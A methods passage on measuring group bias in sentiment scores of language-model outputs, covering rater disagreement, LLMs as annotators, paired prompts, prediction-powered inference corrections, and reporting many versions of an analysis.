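Reducing the new ratings to one label per word would discard the disagreement again. A researcher can instead keep every rating and count the model's answer for a word as biased only if few people gave the same answer. In the made-up example below, 20 people rate three words, and the model labels all three negative.

| Word | People who say negative | Neutral | Positive | Biased by the majority label? | Biased if under 10% of people agree with the model? |
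|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *deadly* | 19 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| *rural* | 6 | 12 | 2 | Yes | No |
| *carrots* | 0 | 19 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Twenty raters are too few to be sure that hardly anyone considers the word *carrots* negative. Even if none of them calls it negative, up to 14% of people might, at 95% confidence. Ruling out 10% takes 29 raters, none of whom calls the word negative, and ruling out 5% takes 59. With VADER's ten published ratings per word, the share could be as high as 26% even if none of the ten is negative.

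The rule is lenient, because a model can stay within the human range on every word and still be far outside it overall. Suppose 30% of people would call each of 100 words negative, and the model calls all 100 negative. Many people would agree with each answer, but a typical person would call only about 30 of the words negative. So the researcher also has to compare the model's total with the totals of individual raters.

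Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They wanted to know when a language model can replace human annotators, but the same calculation shows whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another. It leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the model with everyone else. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model passes against that person if the data show that

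ρ_model > ρ_person − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. It can replace the annotators if it passes against at least half of them. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. In a bias test, cost is irrelevant, so ε should be much smaller or zero. The burden of proof is also on the model, which can fail simply because there are too few items, so a failure is not evidence of bias.

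The original test requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*, which draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three drops by more than a small margin. In their simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups of annotators usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller group's views. They recommend running the test separately in each group, which matters for words that one community uses differently from everyone else.

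No test of this kind can detect an error that the raters share, and such errors can persist even when raters' judgments are combined. In Smirnov and colleagues' data on emotional events, replacing individual readers' guesses with the majority choice of five readers made errors less common, but the gap between texts by men and by women did not shrink. It was 4.2 percentage points for individual guesses and 5.2 for majority choices.

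### Classifiers and language models as raters

Human labels are too expensive for hundreds of thousands of texts, so many researchers now use a language model instead of VADER. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025) compared VADER with GPT models on 400 posts from two online communities for people with asthma and other lung conditions. Five experts labeled every post. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.59 in one community and 0.52 in the other. Adding VADER as a sixth rater lowered it to 0.41 and 0.45, while adding any of the GPT models raised it slightly, to about 0.60 and 0.55.

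The language models had an advantage because their prompts included the experts' rules for labeling posts. VADER can't use such rules, which is also a practical reason to prefer a language model. Neutral posts remained the hardest to label. In the asthma community, VADER recognised 8 of the 41 neutral posts, GPT-4.1 28 and GPT-o3 21. The paper prints the same detailed VADER results for the other community, evidently by mistake, since they match only the asthma community's post counts.

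*Generic Embedding-Based Lexicons for Transparent and Reproducible Text Scoring* (2024) reports the opposite result, but its comparison is less convincing. On sentences from financial news, GPT-4o's accuracy was 49%, while that of five lexicons was 59% to 60%. But GPT-4o's output stated that it had used TextBlob, which is itself a lexicon tool, so the test may not have measured how well the model itself classifies sentiment. The lexicons' nearly identical results also suggest that the regression fitted to their scores usually predicted the most common class.

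How much a language model can be trusted depends heavily on the task. Omar and colleagues ran their test on 18 models and 20 datasets, including images and sound. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. Every model passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set of hate speech. Text about social groups may well be closer to the hate speech. They also found that about 100 items were often enough for the test, so it is practical for researchers to run it on their own texts first.

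A rater that agrees well with people on average can still favour some groups. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the politician. Only the name changed, so the answer should have stayed the same. They measured how much it varied by the average entropy over the *m* sentences:

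inconsistency = −(1/*m*) Σ Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of names for which the model gives a particular answer to a sentence. If every name gets the same answer, a sentence contributes zero. If 80% of the names get "positive" and 20% get "neutral", it contributes 0.72 with logarithms to base 2.

All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They tended to give more positive answers for politicians of the centre and left than for those of the right and far right. The larger Qwen and Llama models were more biased than the smaller ones, so choosing a more capable rater may not help, although these models are much less capable than those of 2026. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones of the same gender, birth year and country reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy. Researchers can replace names in a model's output in the same way before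 another model scores it.

Bias can also enter a trained classifier through the people who labeled its training data. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, tested a Polish classifier they had trained on political texts labeled by 20 annotators. It scored politicians' names for valence from 0 to 100. After adjustment for gender, the averages for the four opposition parties were 3 to 6 points higher than the ruling party's. The researchers then removed the 459 training texts that mentioned the politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the classifier. The differences shrank to between 0.8 and 3.7 points.

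Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the annotators' political views passed into the model, but their evidence is inconclusive. Fifteen annotators answered two questions about politics. All supported the freedom of gay men and lesbians to live as they choose, and they were divided about reducing income differences. The classifier gave somewhat higher scores to politicians from Konfederacja, a party of the right and far right, although a socially progressive team might be expected to favour the progressive party. Plisiecki and colleagues call the link to the annotators' beliefs "not definitive" and suggest a general dislike of the government as another explanation. The texts may also have been more critical of the government, in which case even fair labels would have produced the same lean.

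They recommend lexicons as a more neutral alternative because people rate each word separately, without context. A list that contains no politicians' names avoids the problem they found. But they did not test a lexicon, and raters' politics could still influence the scores of words such as *tax* or *protest*.

### Prompts that differ only in the group

Paired prompts reduce the damage from bad labels without replacing them. The researcher gives the model two prompts that are identical except for the group, and compares the scores of the answers. If the score is a plain sum of valences, the false part of the gap between groups A and B is

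false gap = Σ *e*(*w*) × [*f*_A(*w*) − *f*_B(*w*)],

where *e*(*w*) is the error in word *w*'s valence and *f* is how often the word occurs per text. Suppose a lexicon rates *patient* 1 point too high. If the word occurs five times per 100 texts about each group, the error cancels. If it occurs 25 times per 100 texts about disabled people and five times per 100 about others, it adds 0.2 points to the gap. Errors in the groups' own names hardly ever cancel, because each name occurs mainly in the texts about its own group. With VADER, even equal errors may not cancel exactly, because the compound score is not a plain sum.

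The design also assumes that both prompts should get the same answer. Elbouanani and colleagues rejected sentences that a swap would make false, such as one that calls Donald Trump the US president. Abstract terms are harder to pair. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that *conservatism* and *progressivism* are ideological opposites, but nobody has established that the two words should have equal valence. A difference in score between such words could reflect bias or a difference in their meanings.

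Even a well-matched pair can be unequal in a less obvious way. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted words for six racial groups into three sets of sentence templates and had a range of language models classify the sentiment. Many of the models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences mentioned White people than for the average group. Taken at face value, this would mean the models are biased against White people.

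Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect a different cause. American writers often mention a person's race only if the person is not White, a pattern linguists call markedness. The models may misread "a White CEO" because the phrase is unusual. The researchers found similar irregularities for gender and sexuality. They did not train a model on text that mentions every group's race equally often, which would be necessary to prove the explanation.

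One suggestion is to add a prompt that names no group. Suppose the average scores are 0.30 for "a CEO", 0.10 for "a White CEO" and 0.12 for "a Black CEO". Mentioning race lowers the score by about 0.2, while the choice of race changes it by only 0.02. A test without the first prompt would miss the larger effect. The prompt without a group is still an imperfect baseline because "a CEO" can refer to people of any race.

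### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

Researchers who score many texts can estimate the tool's error and subtract it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a general method. A tool labels *N* texts, people and the tool both label another *n* texts from the same source, and the estimate is

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ).

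Here *f* is the tool's label for a text (1 for negative, 0 otherwise) and *Y* is the human label. The first sum runs over the *N* texts and the second over the *n* texts with human labels. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + var(*f*)/*N*).

Suppose VADER labels 13% of 10,000 texts about group A and 21% of 10,000 texts about group B as negative. People then label another 400 random texts about each group and find 40 negative texts in each sample. VADER correctly flags 32 of the 40 in each sample, but it also wrongly flags 18 texts about A and 54 about B. It therefore labels 12.5% of A's sample and 21.5% of B's as negative, which is too high by 2.5 and 11.5 points. Subtracting these errors from the original 13% and 21% gives corrected rates of 10.5% for A and 9.5% for B.

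| Method | Group A | Group B | B minus A, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER alone | 13.0% | 21.0% | 8.0 | 7.0 to 9.0 |
| Hand labels alone | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0 | -4.2 to 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5% | 9.5% | -1.0 | -5.6 to 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 10.3% | 9.8% | -0.5 | -3.9 to 2.9 |

Using VADER alone gives the narrowest and most misleading confidence interval, because the interval accounts for chance variation but not for VADER's errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues simulated this problem in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). With labels that were 90% accurate, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

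In the example, the original correction does slightly worse than hand labels alone because VADER makes so many mistakes about group B. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this weakness by adjusting how much the tool counts:

estimate = average hand label + λ × (tool's average over the *N* texts − tool's average over the hand-labeled texts).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the tool. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.59 for A and 0.33 for B. Getting equally narrow intervals from hand labels alone would take about 600 texts per group, so VADER's 20,000 automatic labels narrow the intervals as much as about 200 extra hand labels per group would, and a more accurate tool would replace more hand labels.

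The Rogan-Gladen estimator is an older correction that uses the tool's sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*:

true share = (measured share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) prefers PPI++ because its estimates vary less, especially when the tool is little better than guessing. Measuring *Se* and *Sp* once and reusing them in the older formula is convenient, but it can make a comparison worse. In the example, applying group A's error rates to both groups gives 10.7% for A and 21.3% for B, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 10.7.

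Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse failure when comparing two language models' answers to biology questions. Using the same judge error rates for both models made the more accurate one look less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. One of the judges had an *Se* + *Sp* − 1 of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Comparisons between social groups carry the same risk, so people should label a separate sample for each group.

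Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, also works when some texts are more likely than others to get a hand label. It gives each text the corrected value

*Ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π)(*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is a prediction of the human label from the tool's score and other information, *R* is 1 if a person labeled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for labeling. A researcher might have people label half the texts that VADER calls negative and 5% of the rest. A correction to one of the rest then counts 20 times, since the text stands for 20 like it. The corrected values can go into a regression that includes the group, the prompt and the length of the answer. Egami and colleagues show that the results are valid even if the tool is badly biased, provided that π is known and above zero for every text. A handful of examples that the researcher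 picked for being interesting would not qualify.

All these methods correct averages but don't change the label of any individual word or text. They can still estimate how many labels in an answer key are wrong. If people checked a random 100 of Garg and colleagues' 400 neutral words and rejected 20 labels, about 20% of all 400 labels would be wrong, give or take 7 points. The methods also treat the human labels as true, so any prejudice in those labels remains in the corrected result.

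### Repeating the analysis with other choices

Some of the uncertainty comes from the researcher's choices, such as which scores to count as neutral. In recent studies that use VADER, the neutral range of the compound score is -0.05 to 0.05 in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), -0.1 to 0.1 in Li and colleagues' comparison, and -0.5 to 0.5 in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*.

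A researcher who labels text with a language model instead of a lexicon still has to make choices, such as which model and prompt to use. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and in 66.5% when the choice was limited to the best models. At least one combination gave the correct conclusion in 98.9% of cases, but a researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one.

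It is therefore better to run many reasonable versions of the analysis and report them all. For example, four lexicons, three neutral ranges and two ways of splitting long answers make 24 analyses. The report can give the median gap, the smallest and largest gaps, and the number of analyses that favour each group. This spread is not a confidence interval, because the lexicons include words taken from one another and every analysis uses the same texts. If 23 of the 24 results favour the same group, the finding doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, though the lexicons may still share an error.

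Varying the sample of words shows how much a result depends on particular entries. If Garg and colleagues had drawn a new random sample of 400 similar words, their figure of 39.25% would usually have been between 34% and 44%. Their results varied far more than that between tests and settings, so the choice of method matters more here than the sample of words.

Researchers can also use a lexicon to check a language model's labels. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) does this but warns that its word list came from talks about finance and world politics and lacks the cautious phrases that academics often use. If the two methods disagree about an academic's talk, the researcher should first check how many of the relevant words the lexicon contains.

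### A procedure for using a lexicon

Before collecting any data, researchers should write down which groups or words ought to get equal scores and why, and decide which lexicons and neutral ranges to try. They should then check the lexicon entries for every group name and for the 100 or so listed words that appear most often in a pilot sample of the model's output. Next, at least three people, including members of the groups concerned, should label 50 to 100 pilot texts per group. A tool that does little better than guessing for any group is unsuitable. If the lexicon will serve as an answer key, people should label the words themselves in the pilot, and only words on which nearly everyone agrees should be kept.

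The test should include prompts that name no group, and a control pair for which nobody expects a difference, such as two invented surnames. A large gap for the control pair would reveal a fault in the method. Researchers should mask group names before scoring. It also helps to record each group's average answer length, share of refusals and share of texts with no words from the lexicon, since a difference in any of these can produce a gap in the scores.

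After the tool scores the texts, people should label a random sample from each group without seeing the scores, and with the group's name hidden where possible. If about 10% of the texts are negative, measuring the gap to within 3 percentage points takes about 770 hand labels per group, or fewer with PPI++. The researcher can then correct the estimate, run the other planned versions, and list the words that contribute most to the gap. Reading some of the texts that contain those words will show whether the model insulted a group, described an illness or repeated the prompt.
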